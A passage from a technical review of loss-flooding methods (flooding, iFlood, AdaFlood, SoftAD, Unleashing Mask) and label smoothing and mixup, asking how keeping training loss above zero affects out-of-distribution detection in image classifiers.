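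Ishida and colleagues also checked whether the flooded networks still fitted their training data. Raising the flood level eventually caused training errors, but the level with the best validation accuracy often left the training error at zero. They conclude that fitting every training label can be useful while driving the loss to zero is harmful. Their results support this for classification with noisy labels. All these experiments measured accuracy or loss on ordinary test data, and none included OOD inputs.

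### What the theorem proves

Ishida and colleagues support the method with a theorem about estimating a model's loss. Let $R$ be the model's expected loss on new data and $\hat R$ its average loss on a random training sample. The flooded estimate is $\tilde R = |\hat R - b| + b$. For any fixed model,

$$\text{if } b \le R, \quad \text{then } \; \mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde R - R)^2\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[(\hat R - R)^2\big]$$

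The inequality is strict if $b$ is below $R$ and the training loss has some chance of falling below $b$. Flooding then estimates the true loss with lower mean squared error.

To see why, suppose the expected loss $R$ is 0.30 and the flood level $b$ is 0.10. If the training loss is 0.02, the flooded estimate is 0.18, which is off by 0.12 instead of 0.28. Flooding reflects a training loss below $b$ to the other side of $b$. As long as $b$ is no higher than $R$, the reflected value is never further from $R$ than the original. If the training loss is above $b$, the two estimates are the same.

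Flooding can make the estimate of the expected loss $R$ worse if $b$ is above $R$. If $R$ is still 0.30 but the flood level is 0.50, a training loss of 0.25 would give a flooded estimate of 0.75, raising the error from 0.05 to 0.45. An engineer doesn't know $R$ exactly but can estimate it reasonably well from held-out data.

The theorem also supports training with flooding less strongly than it may seem to. It applies to a model chosen before seeing the training sample, whereas training fits the weights to that sample. It shows that flooding can improve the estimate of a model's loss, but not that flooding produces a better model. The expected loss $R$ covers only inputs from the training distribution, so the theorem doesn't address how the model scores unfamiliar inputs.

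### iFlood: a level for each example

Two networks can have the same average loss but very different losses on individual examples. Xie and colleagues compare a network whose loss is $b$ on every training example with one whose loss is zero on half of them and $2b$ on the rest. The flooding loss is the same for both. If $b = 0.4$, the first network gives the correct class a probability of 0.67 on every example and makes no errors. The second gives it a probability of only 0.45 on half the examples, and may misclassify some of them.

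Their method, iFlood, moves the absolute value inside the average, so that each example has to approach the flood level by itself. Writing $\ell_i$ for the cross-entropy on example $i$ and $n$ for the number of examples, the objective is

$$\tilde J_{\text{iFlood}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(|\ell_i - b| + b\big)$$

The sign of each example's gradient now depends only on its own loss. This also removes the mismatch between the full-batch and mini-batch objectives, because an average of per-example terms has the same expected value however the examples are grouped. With a batch size of one, flooding and iFlood are identical.

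When Xie and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with $b = 0.03$, the losses of individual examples ranged up to about 0.3 under flooding but stayed close to 0.03 under iFlood. Accuracy rose from 94.59% to 94.95% on CIFAR-10 and from 78.24% to 79.06% on CIFAR-100, averaged over five runs. These gains are modest, but iFlood did better than flooding on all seven image and text datasets tested.

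iFlood also gave more consistent networks than flooding. Xie and colleagues measured how much the predicted probabilities on the training images differed between two networks trained in the same way. On CIFAR-10 the average distance was 0.022 with flooding and 0.005 with iFlood. With ordinary training it was 0.0003, as expected, since ordinary networks all end up nearly certain of the training labels. Detection results for flooded networks are therefore likely to vary more between runs, so testing detection in them takes more runs.

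iFlood also has an interpretation for noisy labels. If a share $\alpha$ of labels is wrong at random, Xie and colleagues show that a suitable flood level is $b = -\log(1-\alpha)$, because it asks for a probability of $1-\alpha$ on each given label. For 10% noise this is about 0.105. In their experiments, iFlood's advantage over flooding grew as they corrupted more labels.

The target probability also limits the network's confidence. With $b = 0.03$, iFlood pushes every training example towards a probability of 0.97, including easy ones that the network could classify with near certainty. Bae and colleagues found that this made iFlood networks poorly calibrated at high confidence.

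### AdaFlood: a level set by difficulty

A single flood level is a poor fit for data in which some images are obvious and others are ambiguous or mislabelled. Bae and colleagues give each example its own level $b_i$:

$$\tilde J_{\text{AdaFlood}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big(|\ell_i - b_i| + b_i\big)$$

To set the levels, they split the training data into parts and train auxiliary networks, each with one part left out. The network that never saw example $i$ then predicts its label. If $q_i$ is the probability it gives to that label, the level is

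$$b_i = -\log\big((1-\gamma)\,q_i + \gamma\big)$$

The constant $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, mixes the auxiliary network's prediction with the given label. At $\gamma = 1$, every flood level is zero and flooding is off. At $\gamma = 0$, training would push the main network to reproduce the auxiliary network's mistakes. With $\gamma = 0.5$, an easy image with $q_i = 0.96$ has a flood level of 0.02, and a hard one with $q_i = 0.05$ has a level of 0.64. The hard image's target probability is 0.53, so the network can still classify it correctly, but training doesn't push it to become confident.

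Leaving the example out is essential because a network trained on mislabelled examples eventually gives them a low loss too, so its losses no longer distinguish wrong labels from correct ones. Bae and colleagues show this on synthetic data. The held-out probability $q_i$ is closely related to the second term of the memorisation score described earlier, which is the chance of getting an example right without training on it. AdaFlood therefore sets the highest flood levels for examples that a network can learn only by memorising them.

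Training many auxiliary networks takes a lot of compute. For ResNet-18, Bae and colleagues use a shortcut: they train one network on all the data, then reset its last layers and retrain them with each part of the data left out in turn. The flood levels from this shortcut had a rank correlation of 0.63 with those from 50 separately trained networks. Training ten full auxiliary networks took three to four times as long as the shortcut and gave a main network of the same quality.

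The table shows their ResNet-18 test accuracies, averaged over three runs.

| Training data | Weight decay | Ordinary training | Flooding | iFlood | AdaFlood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | No | 87.80% | 87.57% | 87.96% | 88.38% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 90.35% | 90.09% | 90.57% | 90.82% |
| CIFAR-100 | No | 56.59% | 55.88% | 56.32% | 57.25% |
| CIFAR-100 | Yes | 61.49% | 60.96% | 61.63% | 62.31% |

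AdaFlood was the best of the four methods in every row, beating ordinary training by at most 0.9 points. The methods barely differed on house numbers. On CIFAR-100, AdaFlood was also the best calibrated. With wrong labels added to CIFAR-10, both iFlood and AdaFlood did much better than flooding, and AdaFlood did better than iFlood once more than half the labels were wrong.

The flood level can also vary by class instead of by example. *Class-wise Flooding Regularization for Imbalanced Image Classification* (2025) describes this approach for datasets in which some classes have many more images than others.

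### SoftAD: a smooth switch

Under flooding, a loss just above the flood level produces a full step down and a loss just below it a full step up. Holland and Nakatani (2023), in *Soft ascent-descent as a stable and flexible alternative to flooding*, replace this switch with a gradual one. Their method, SoftAD, treats each example separately, like iFlood, but uses a smooth curve in place of the absolute value:

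$$\tilde J_{\text{SoftAD}} = b + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho(\ell_i - b), \qquad \rho(x) = \sqrt{x^2+1} - 1$$

The gradient of each example's loss gets a weight equal to the slope of $\rho$:

$$\rho'(\ell_i - b) = \frac{\ell_i - b}{\sqrt{(\ell_i - b)^2 + 1}}$$

This weight is zero at the flood level and grows with the distance from it, but never exceeds 1, which limits the influence of extreme losses.

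A batch of three images shows how the methods differ. Suppose $b = 0.1$ and the losses are 0.01 and 0.05 for two typical images and 0.40 for an atypical one. Their AdaFlood levels, in the same order, are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.64. The table shows the weight on each image's gradient. A positive weight lowers the image's loss, and a negative one raises it.

| Method | Typical, loss 0.01 | Typical, loss 0.05 | Atypical, loss 0.40 |
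|---|---|---|---|
| Flooding | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| iFlood | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| AdaFlood | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| SoftAD | −0.09 | −0.05 | +0.29 |

Flooding lowers all three losses because their average, 0.15, is above the flood level. Only AdaFlood raises the loss on the atypical image.

Holland and Nakatani trained networks from scratch on four image datasets and compared SoftAD with ordinary training, flooding and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a method that seeks flat regions and needs twice the computation per step. Accuracy was similar for all four, with SAM slightly ahead. The gap between test loss and training loss differed much more. On CIFAR-10 it was 3.27 for ordinary training, 1.51 for SAM, 1.24 for flooding and 1.17 for SoftAD. On CIFAR-100 it was 7.60, 3.67, 3.11 and 2.70, in the same order.

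Holding up the training loss shrinks this gap somewhat by itself. But SoftAD also had the lowest test loss on every image dataset, so most of the improvement is real. Its networks had the smallest weights too, which should limit the growth of the logits, although this growth does not necessarily harm detection.

SoftAD still requires choosing a level. On CIFAR-100, the average level selected by validation accuracy was 0.22 for SoftAD and 0.01 for flooding. These levels are hard to compare because SoftAD only weakly pushes up the loss on examples below its level. Holland and Nakatani name the choice of level as the main open problem.

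### No direct test on OOD detection

There seems to be no published comparison of OOD detection between ordinary networks and classifiers trained with flooding, iFlood, AdaFlood or SoftAD as originally proposed. The closest work is Zhu and colleagues' Unleashing Mask, which uses the flooding objective mainly to bring an already trained network back to a higher loss.

Flooding's classification results are a poor substitute for out-of-distribution detection results. In Zhu and colleagues' main experiment, test accuracy was still improving while detection got worse, so a flood level chosen for accuracy could easily be wrong for detection. AdaFlood's better calibration doesn't settle whether flooding improves detection either.

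Holding the loss at its epoch-60 value would not necessarily reproduce the epoch-60 network, which still misclassified some atypical training images. The flood levels that Ishida and colleagues found best often left no training errors, so their networks had learned such images, though with less confidence. If learning atypical images is what damages detection, flooding at those levels might not prevent the damage. A higher level would allow some training errors, but flooding does not determine which examples the network gets wrong.

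Comparing flooding's successors could help separate the competing explanations. If detection weakens because the network memorises atypical examples, AdaFlood should protect it best, because it keeps the loss higher on the examples that require memorisation. iFlood with a low level should do little, since it makes the network fit atypical images to the same low loss as the rest. If detection weakens because the network learns redundant features, as Cheng and colleagues argue, holding the loss up may not be enough with any of these methods, because the weights keep changing and the network could keep learning weak features at a constant loss.

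Flooding could even make softmax confidence a worse detection score. Under iFlood with $b = 0.03$, training pushes the predicted probability for a cat photograph from 0.999 back towards 0.97, but no term in the loss limits the confidence on a house number. If the house number stays at 0.98, it ranks above a cat at 0.97. Confidence may well fall on both, perhaps further on the house number, but the objective does not guarantee this.

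A useful experiment would train several networks at each flood level, with some levels high enough to leave atypical images unlearned. It would compare each flooded network with an early-stopped checkpoint at the same training loss, to separate the effect of the loss level from that of continued training. The researchers would need to choose the flood level without using the OOD test data, and to measure both near-OOD and far-OOD detection, using scores from logits and from features.

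## Returning a trained network to a higher loss: Unleashing Mask

Zhu and colleagues designed Unleashing Mask for networks that have already finished training, for which an engineer may have no earlier checkpoint. The method fine-tunes the network with the flooding objective, using only the original training data, until the training loss has risen to a chosen level. They intend this to make the network forget the atypical examples that they blame for the decline in detection late in training.

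### Using a mask to choose the loss

Unleashing Mask takes its flood level from the trained network itself. Let $w^*$ be the trained weights, and let the mask $m$ be a list of ones and zeros, one entry per weight, with zeros for a small, randomly chosen share of them. Multiplying each weight by its entry, written $m \odot w^*$, switches off the chosen weights and damages the network slightly. The damaged network's average loss on the $n$ training examples becomes the flood level:

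$$\hat b = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(m \odot w^*)$$

The method then restores the missing weights and fine-tunes the whole network, starting from $w^*$, with

$$J_{\text{UM}}(w) = |J(w) - \hat b| + \hat b$$

Suppose the trained network has a loss of 0.01 and the masked copy a loss of 0.10. Fine-tuning raises the trained network's loss to 0.10 and then holds it there. The mask only sets this target loss, so the finished network keeps all its weights, though fine-tuning changes their values.

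Unleashing Mask switches off some of the network's weights because a small amount of damage should mainly affect the examples that the network only just fits. Suppose that masking a two-class network shifts each example's margin by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1.5. An image with a margin of 1 then has a 25% chance of being misclassified, while an image with a margin of 8 has a chance of less than one in a million. Much of the masked network's loss would therefore come from images close to the decision boundary, where Zhu and colleagues found many atypical ones.

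But the fine-tuning objective contains only the average, $\hat b$, so it does not identify which images those are, and entering the same number by hand would give the same objective. The mask ratio, which determines how many weights the mask removes, must also be chosen. Removing more weights usually gives a higher loss. A ratio may transfer between datasets more easily than a loss, since the same ratio can produce a different flood level for each network.

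Holland and Nakatani suggest another way to set the level. An engineer would estimate the Bayes error (the lowest error any classifier could achieve on the data), decide how large a drop in accuracy is tolerable, and work backwards to a loss. This would not require unfamiliar images either. But it would tie the level to accuracy, which was a poor guide to detection in Zhu and colleagues' main training run.

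### Which examples the network forgets

Gradient ascent tends to make the network forget the examples it fits least well before the others. The loss gradient on the correct logit is $p_y - 1$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class, so an ascent step pushes ten times as hard on an image with $p_y = 0.90$ as on one with $p_y = 0.99$. The difference widens as training continues, because the gradient grows in magnitude as the probability falls. In a two-class model where each image's margin could move independently, the first image's probability would fall from 0.90 to 0.50 in the time the second's fell from 0.99 to 0.989.

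In a real network the margins cannot move independently, because all images share the same weights. Weakening a feature that identifies one odd-looking bird may also lower the network's confidence on ordinary birds. *Class-wise Flooding Regularization for Imbalanced Image Classification* also points out that in flooding, the average loss of a mini-batch determines whether each step is descent or ascent. Once the loss reaches the flood level, the two kinds of step alternate. The descent steps also act most strongly on the hard images, so the network may learn some of them again.

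So the network could settle at $\hat b$ either by forgetting a few images and keeping high confidence on the rest, or by becoming slightly less confident on all of them. Only the first outcome matches Zhu and colleagues' explanation. If the fine-tuned network misclassified mostly the same training images as the epoch-60 network, that would be good evidence for their explanation.

### UMAP: a separate network for detection

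Forgetting training examples can make a classifier less accurate. Zhu and colleagues therefore offer a variant, UMAP (short for Unleashing Mask Adopts Pruning), which leaves the trained weights $w^*$ unchanged. It learns a second mask, $m_p$, that removes some of them, and adjusts this mask until the pruned network has the desired loss:

$$J_{\text{UMAP}}(m_p) = |J(m_p \odot w^*) - \hat b| + \hat b$$

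The pruned network computes the detection score, and the original network classifies the input. Suppose four weights in a layer are 2.0, −0.5, 1.2 and 0.1, and UMAP learns the mask 1, 1, 0, 1. The detector uses 2.0, −0.5, 0 and 0.1, while the classifier still uses the original weights.

The two masks have different jobs. The random mask sets the target loss and then drops out, whereas training changes $m_p$ to reach that target. A mask of ones and zeros cannot change gradually, so methods that learn masks commonly give each weight an adjustable score and keep the weights with the highest scores. The gradient for a mask entry is

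$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial m_j} = w_j^* \, \frac{\partial J}{\partial v_j}, \qquad v_j = m_j w_j^*$$

Whether a weight stays therefore depends on both its size and how sensitive the loss is to it. Training adjusts the mask so that the pruned network fits the training data better when its loss is above $\hat b$ and worse when its loss is below $\hat b$.

UMAP guarantees that classification accuracy stays the same, but it has to run each image through the network twice, once with the mask and once without. Storing the mask takes one bit per weight, which adds only about 3% to the size of a network stored in 32-bit numbers.

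Ordinary Unleashing Mask could also protect accuracy if an engineer kept the original network to classify and used the fine-tuned one to detect. This would take two runs per image, as UMAP does, but would double the storage. UMAP's main practical advantage is therefore that it needs less storage, although restricting the detector to a subset of the original weights may also affect how well it detects.

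### Results on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100

Zhu and colleagues applied Unleashing Mask to DenseNet-101 and measured detection with the energy score, averaged over several OOD datasets:

| Training data | Measure | Ordinary training | Unleashing Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | FPR95 | 42.69% | 33.29% |
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 94.01% | 92.80% |
| CIFAR-100 | FPR95 | 78.46% | 74.05% |
| CIFAR-100 | Accuracy | 74.86% | 64.55% |

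On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned network accepted 22% fewer unfamiliar images than the original. It also made 121 more mistakes on the 10,000 test images, which raised the error rate by a fifth. On CIFAR-100, the fine-tuned network accepted only 6% fewer unfamiliar images and made more than a thousand extra mistakes.

Ordinary variation between training runs is too small to explain the improvement on CIFAR-10. Cheng and colleagues found that the FPR95 of ODIN on a normally trained network varied by plus or minus 3.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.5 points on CIFAR-100. Such variation is harder to rule out as the explanation for the 4.4-point improvement on CIFAR-100.

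AUROC on CIFAR-100 also stayed about the same. AUROC is the area under a curve that covers every possible threshold, so if results improve at one threshold and the area doesn't change, that implies they got worse at others. Unleashing Mask helped a detector that accepts 95% of familiar images, but it could have hurt one with a stricter or looser threshold.

Fine-tuning is worthwhile only if unfamiliar images are common enough. The following estimates treat misclassifying a familiar image and accepting an unfamiliar one as equally bad, and ignore the 5% of familiar images that the detector rejects. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning prevents 9.4 errors per hundred unfamiliar images and adds 1.2 per hundred familiar ones, so it reduces total errors if more than about 11% of the inputs are unfamiliar. On CIFAR-100, the threshold is about 70%. Few classifiers receive mostly unfamiliar inputs, so an engineer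 with a CIFAR-100 network would do better to keep the original weights for classification.

The much larger drop in accuracy on CIFAR-100 is consistent with the network having forgotten atypical examples. CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10, so an unusual image may be the only training example that resembles some test images, and forgetting it can cause new mistakes. But a general loss of useful features would also lower accuracy, and CIFAR-100 has many similar classes that differ only in fine details, so we cannot determine the cause from accuracy alone.

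### Early stopping, weight decay and dropout

Zhu and colleagues' comparison with standard remedies for overfitting used the energy score as well. In that comparison the FPR95 of the ordinary DenseNet-101 on CIFAR-10 was 38.3%, not 42.69%, so it is fairer to look at how far each method moved the result from its own baseline:

| Method | Baseline FPR95 | FPR95 with the method | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
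| Early stopping on accuracy | 38.3% | 37.8% | −0.5 |
| Weight decay of 0.01 | 38.3% | 47.6% | +9.3 |
| Dropout rate of 0.3 | 38.3% | 51.2% | +12.9 |
| Unleashing Mask | 42.7% | 33.3% | −9.4 |

Unleashing Mask outperforms the ordinary network whichever baseline is used, but its advantage shrinks from 9.4 points to 5.0 if the baseline is 38.3%.

With WRN-40-4, however, the gains from weight decay and dropout were close to those from Unleashing Mask with DenseNet-101. Standard regularisation can therefore help detection, but these results do not show that it does so reliably.

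The comparison is also hard to interpret because the methods don't hold the training loss at the same value. Weight decay and dropout affect the loss indirectly and change the network throughout training, whereas Unleashing Mask starts from a network that has already learned its features. A weight decay of 0.01 is also strong for this kind of image classifier, and a milder setting might have avoided the harm to DenseNet-101. A fair comparison would tune weight decay as much as the mask ratio.

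Early stopping on accuracy is a weak baseline for another reason. When accuracy is still rising late in training, this method stops late, at a loss barely higher than the final one. Its failure is therefore little evidence against stopping earlier, at a point chosen from the training loss.

### ImageNet and the choice of mask ratio

On ImageNet, Unleashing Mask lowered the average FPR95 of the energy score from 57.45% to 47.29%, with a flood level of about 0.6. That loss is much higher than "slightly above zero", since a network with a loss of 0.6 on every training image would give each correct class a probability of 0.55.

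The result shows that the method can work on large images and a thousand classes, which matters because many detection methods do well only on small datasets. However, Zhu and colleagues used an OOD dataset to tune the mask ratio for ImageNet. Fine-tuning still used no unfamiliar images, but the choice of flood level depended on them. The 10-point improvement is therefore an estimate of what the method can do when an engineer has suitable unfamiliar images for tuning.

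An engineer may not have such images. *MetaOOD* (2024), which proposes a way to select detectors automatically, starts from the premise that both the unfamiliar inputs and their distributions are unknown during training. It also warns that ID confidence, an obvious substitute for OOD data when choosing a detector, can lead to a poor choice.

Tuning on artificial images is another option, but the results can depend heavily on which images are used. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) compares tuning with Gaussian noise, tuning with adversarial noise, and its own method. It applies all three to ASH, a detector that removes most of a network's activations in a late layer before computing a score. For ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial noise gave the best AUROC on five of six OOD test sets. With CIFAR-100, it was best on only two, and the paper's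 own method was best on three.

The differences could be large. On one of the CIFAR-100 test sets, ASH had an AUROC of 83.1% when tuned with adversarial noise and 73.8% when tuned with the paper's method, with little variation between runs. The paper did not tune Unleashing Mask, whose mask ratio may be more or less sensitive than ASH's settings. But since the tuning data alone made a nine-point difference for ASH, it would be useful to have ImageNet results for a mask ratio chosen without any OOD images.

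### Near-OOD detection

Unleashing Mask can make it harder to detect OOD images that closely resemble the training classes. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as the OOD set, AUROC fell from 75.31% to 66.12%. The network ranked about a quarter of the pairs of CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 images incorrectly before fine-tuning, and about a third afterwards.

This is a serious drawback, and it is consistent with the loss of accuracy. CIFAR-100 includes buses and pickup trucks, while CIFAR-10 has cars and larger trucks. A network needs detailed features to recognise that a CIFAR-10 truck is not a pickup truck, and it needs similar features to tell a pickup truck from a bus. Fine-tuning that makes the network worse at classifying pickup trucks and buses may well make it worse at rejecting CIFAR-10 trucks. House numbers and textures differ more obviously from the training images,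 so a network can lose fine detail and still reject them.

If this is right, the best flood level for far-OOD images may be too high for near-OOD ones, and averaging results over both would hide the conflict. An engineer would have to decide which kind of unfamiliar input matters more before choosing a mask ratio. UMAP does not remove the problem, because it uses the original weights to preserve classification accuracy, but its detector still comes from a network pushed towards a higher loss.

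### Did the higher loss cause the improvement?

Unleashing Mask is better evidence than a curve from one training run because it is an intervention. The DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 detected far more unfamiliar images from other datasets after fine-tuning raised its loss. But fine-tuning also changed the weights, so the result doesn't show how much the higher loss itself mattered.

Halving every logit of a well-fitted network would also raise its loss, but would not change its decisions or its ranking of inputs by maximum logit. A higher loss is therefore not enough to improve detection, which also depends on how the network reaches that loss.

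Unleashing Mask lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 74.86% to 64.55%, so it did more than shrink the logits, which would have left accuracy unchanged. Detection may have improved because the network forgot atypical examples, or because alternating ascent and descent moved it towards gentler slopes in the loss, as Karakida and colleagues showed for flooding. The extra training could also have had an effect of its own, since Cheng and colleagues found that even small random changes to the weights could shift AUROC sharply.

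A basic control would fine-tune a second copy of the network with ordinary cross-entropy, for the same number of steps and at the same learning rate. Any difference between the copies would come from the flooding objective. Comparing the flooded network with a checkpoint from the original run, saved when the loss first fell to $\hat b$, would show whether fine-tuning has any benefit over stopping earlier.

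A different comparison could test the role of atypical examples. AdaFlood, the method of Bae and colleagues, gives each training image its own flood level according to its difficulty. Researchers could fine-tune one copy of the network with these levels and another with the same levels shuffled at random among the images. The average target loss would be the same, but only the first copy would have high targets on the atypical images. If it detected unfamiliar images better, the likely reason would be that it had forgotten those atypical images. If the two copies did equally well, that would be evidence against this explanation.

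### Later work on undertrained networks

Few independent tests of Unleashing Mask seem to exist, but later papers have tested some of the ideas behind it. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) supports the claim that a fully trained network is not necessarily the best detector. It uses Glow, the generative model described earlier, and scores each image by its gradients in different layers of the network. Partly trained models detected unfamiliar images at least as well as fully trained ones.

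The effect of further training depended on the dataset. On images of house numbers, the gap between the scores of familiar and unfamiliar images shrank until the scores overlapped. On ImageNet32, a version of ImageNet with tiny images, the gap kept growing, although the best detection did not require a large gap. This is a reason to doubt that one rule about training length or loss will suit every dataset. Glow has no classes and no cross-entropy loss, so these results cannot confirm Zhu and colleagues' account of atypical examples in classifiers.

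### Pruning without a loss floor

UMAP combines a higher training loss with fewer weights, and at least some of the benefit of such a method might come from pruning alone. Cheng and colleagues improved detection by pruning without keeping the training loss high. Their full method, Average of Pruning, combines pruning with a running average of the weights, and the resulting network works with any post-hoc detector.

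*Embracing Unknown Step by Step* (2024) found the opposite when the network was sparse during training. It trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with RigL, which keeps most connections switched off and changes which ones are active as training goes on. The AUROC of softmax confidence fell as the share of missing weights rose from 80% to 90%, 95% and 99%. So removing weights does not always improve detection, and if UMAP's gain comes from pruning, it probably depends on which weights the mask keeps.

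Xu and Yang (2024), in *ITP*, question whether any fixed choice of weights is good enough. Detectors that prune weights usually keep the ones that matter most for ID data, but Xu and Yang found that these weights can make the network overconfident on unfamiliar inputs. UMAP may have the same problem, since it learns its mask from the training images and applies it to every input.

ITP prunes in two stages. First, it uses ID data to estimate how much each weight usually contributes to each class, and removes redundant weights. Then, for each new input, it removes weights whose contribution is unusually large. Suppose a weight normally contributes 0.2 to the logit for "cat", with a standard deviation of 0.1. If it contributes 0.6 for a new image, it is four standard deviations above its average, and ITP can switch it off for that image.

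ITP does all this after training, so it doesn't change the original network's weights or training loss. Its results therefore suggest that an engineer can deal with some overconfidence without making the network forget anything. They don't show that ITP would beat UMAP on the same network; that would require a direct comparison.

### Fine-tuning with artificial unfamiliar images

A more recent method also fine-tunes a finished network, but it gives the network examples of what to reject. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-aware Fine-Tuning for OOD Detection*, make artificial OOD images by cutting training images into patches and shuffling them, and by swapping their colour channels. Fine-tuning then takes just 50 steps, less than one pass through the training data. The objective is

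$$\min_{w} \; \max_{\lVert \sigma \rVert \le \rho} \; \lambda\, L_{\text{OOD}}(w + \sigma) + L_{\text{CE}}(w)$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary cross-entropy on familiar images. $L_{\text{OOD}}$ is low when the network spreads its probability evenly over the classes for an artificial image, and $\lambda$ sets how much this term counts. The inner maximum is the highest OOD loss that a small change $\sigma$ to the weights, no larger than $\rho$, can produce. Training therefore has to find weights that keep confidence low on artificial images even after such a change. This is a form of SAM, the earlier method that seeks flat regions of the loss.

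For an ImageNet classifier, the energy score improved on all four OOD test sets:

| OOD images | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 64.91% | 34.59% |
| SUN | 65.33% | 52.98% |
| Places | 73.02% | 63.70% |
| Textures | 80.87% | 30.80% |

The average fell from 71.0% to 45.5%, a larger improvement than the 10 points from Unleashing Mask on ImageNet. But it started from a weaker baseline, and the final figures of 45.5% and 47.29% are close, so these numbers don't show which method is better.

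Detection improved most on textures, possibly because shuffling patches destroys an object's overall shape but leaves its local texture intact, so learning to reject shuffled images helps the model reject pictures that contain only texture. Detection improved much less on the two scene datasets, SUN and Places.

Zhang and colleagues describe their fine-tuning as a kind of machine unlearning, so it has something in common with Unleashing Mask. But their objective still lowers the cross-entropy on familiar images, with no floor to keep it above zero. They attribute the gain to the flatter loss that SAM finds, although their sharpness measure was only about 3% lower with SAM than with ordinary gradient descent (2.06 compared with 2.13). The artificial images may account for much of the gain, since training on them directly makes the network less confident when the usual arrangement of an object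 is missing.

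## Other changes to the loss: label smoothing, mixup and logit normalisation

Like flooding, label smoothing and mixup keep the training loss above zero, but they do it by changing the labels. Engineers often use both to make classifiers more accurate. In most published tests they make out-of-distribution detection worse, at least with scores computed from logits, which suggests that a positive training loss does not improve detection by itself.

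### Labels that put a floor under the loss

An ordinary label has a target probability of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest. Label smoothing takes a share $\beta$ of that target and spreads it evenly over all $C$ classes:

$$\tilde y_c = (1-\beta)\,y_c + \frac{\beta}{C}$$

With ten classes and $\beta = 0.1$, a typical strength, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each wrong one. The loss becomes $-\sum_c \tilde y_c \log p_c$, which is lowest when the network's probabilities equal the targets:

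$$-0.91\log 0.91 \;-\; 9 \times 0.01 \log 0.01 \;=\; 0.086 + 0.414 \;=\; 0.50$$

With ten classes and label smoothing of 0.1, no network can get the smoothed loss below 0.50, and predictions more confident than the smoothed targets raise it. For example, the loss is 0.82 if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999 and splits the rest equally. Most of the 0.50 comes from the wrong classes, so it is not comparable with a flood level. A network that matches the smoothed targets has a cross-entropy of 0.09 against the original labels.

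Mixup trains on blends of two images, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and blends their labels in the same proportion:

$$\tilde x = (1-\lambda)\,x_1 + \lambda\, x_2, \qquad \tilde y = (1-\lambda)\,y_1 + \lambda\, y_2$$

A picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog has targets of 0.7 and 0.3, so its loss is at least 0.61. If the mixing weight $\lambda$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the lowest possible loss for two images of different classes averages 0.50. A variant called CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and splits the label between the two images in proportion to their areas.

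### A more accurate network with worse detection

Torchvision, a companion library to PyTorch, supplies many of the pretrained classifiers that researchers use to test detectors. For several architectures it offers an older set of weights and a newer, more accurate one. Xiong, Xu and Yao compared the two in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2025). For ResNet-50, a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, accuracy rose from 76.2% with the older weights to 80.9% with the newer ones. The AUROC of the maximum logit, averaged over near-OOD and far-OOD images, fell from 83.0% to 72.8%, or about 10 percentage points. The paper's figure of a 12% decrease is relative to the starting value.

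The same thing happened in all five convolutional designs tested with both sets of weights. The drop ranged from 3 points for MobileNet to 16 points for a wide ResNet.

The newer weights come from a training recipe that made many changes at once. To separate their effects, Xiong and colleagues trained ResNet-18 from scratch on ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet. They added one change at a time to the older recipe and averaged three runs of each. The table shows the mean of near-OOD and far-OOD AUROC, calculated from the supplement to *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*.

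| Training recipe | Maximum logit | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Older recipe | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| + label smoothing | 84.0% | 86.3% |
| + mixup and CutMix | 85.1% | 85.6% |
| + label smoothing, mixup and CutMix | 83.3% | 85.7% |
| + random erasing | 86.8% | 85.8% |
| + random image transformations | 86.8% | 85.7% |
| + adjusted weight decay | 87.2% | 85.7% |
| + averaging of weights | 87.8% | 86.4% |
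| + twice as many epochs | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| Full newer recipe | 82.0% | 86.6% |

With the maximum logit as the detection score, the full recipe lowers AUROC by 5.0 points, and changing the labels accounts for 3.7 of them. Blanking out parts of the image or altering its colours, which leaves the label unchanged, has almost no effect on AUROC. At the strengths used in the recipe, CutMix alone lowers AUROC by 4.6 points, compared with 0.5 for mixup alone. The results differ on the smaller CIFAR datasets, where label smoothing does more damage than mixup on CIFAR-10 but less on CIFAR-100.

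These experiments do not fully explain the torchvision result. The drop on ImageNet-200 is half as large as the drop for ResNet-50, which has more layers, five times as many classes and a newer training recipe that runs for 600 epochs.

Doubling the number of epochs from 100 to 200 presumably lowered the training loss further, but AUROC stayed at 87.0%. This does not contradict Zhu and colleagues, who compared checkpoints within one run, because each of these networks completed its own learning-rate schedule. The result suggests that an engineer who already trains for 100 epochs loses little detection performance by training for 200.

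Averaging the weights over training raised far-OOD AUROC from 91.1% to 92.8%, which fits the benefit Cheng and colleagues found. The change to weight decay only switched it off for the normalisation layers, so it did not test stronger weight decay.

### Why the logits lose information

In ordinary training, gradient descent always pushes the correct logit up, because the derivative of the loss with respect to it is $p_y - 1$, which is negative. With smoothed labels, ten classes and $\beta = 0.1$, the derivative becomes $p_y - 0.91$, so gradient descent pushes the correct logit down once the network gives a training image's correct class a probability above 0.91.

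Xiong and colleagues state this as a proposition that label smoothing and mixup both reduce how much each training step raises the largest logit. For label smoothing, the derivative differs from the ordinary one by $\beta(1 - 1/C)$, which is 0.09 with ten classes and $\beta = 0.1$. Their proof assumes that the effect of the other logits is negligible.

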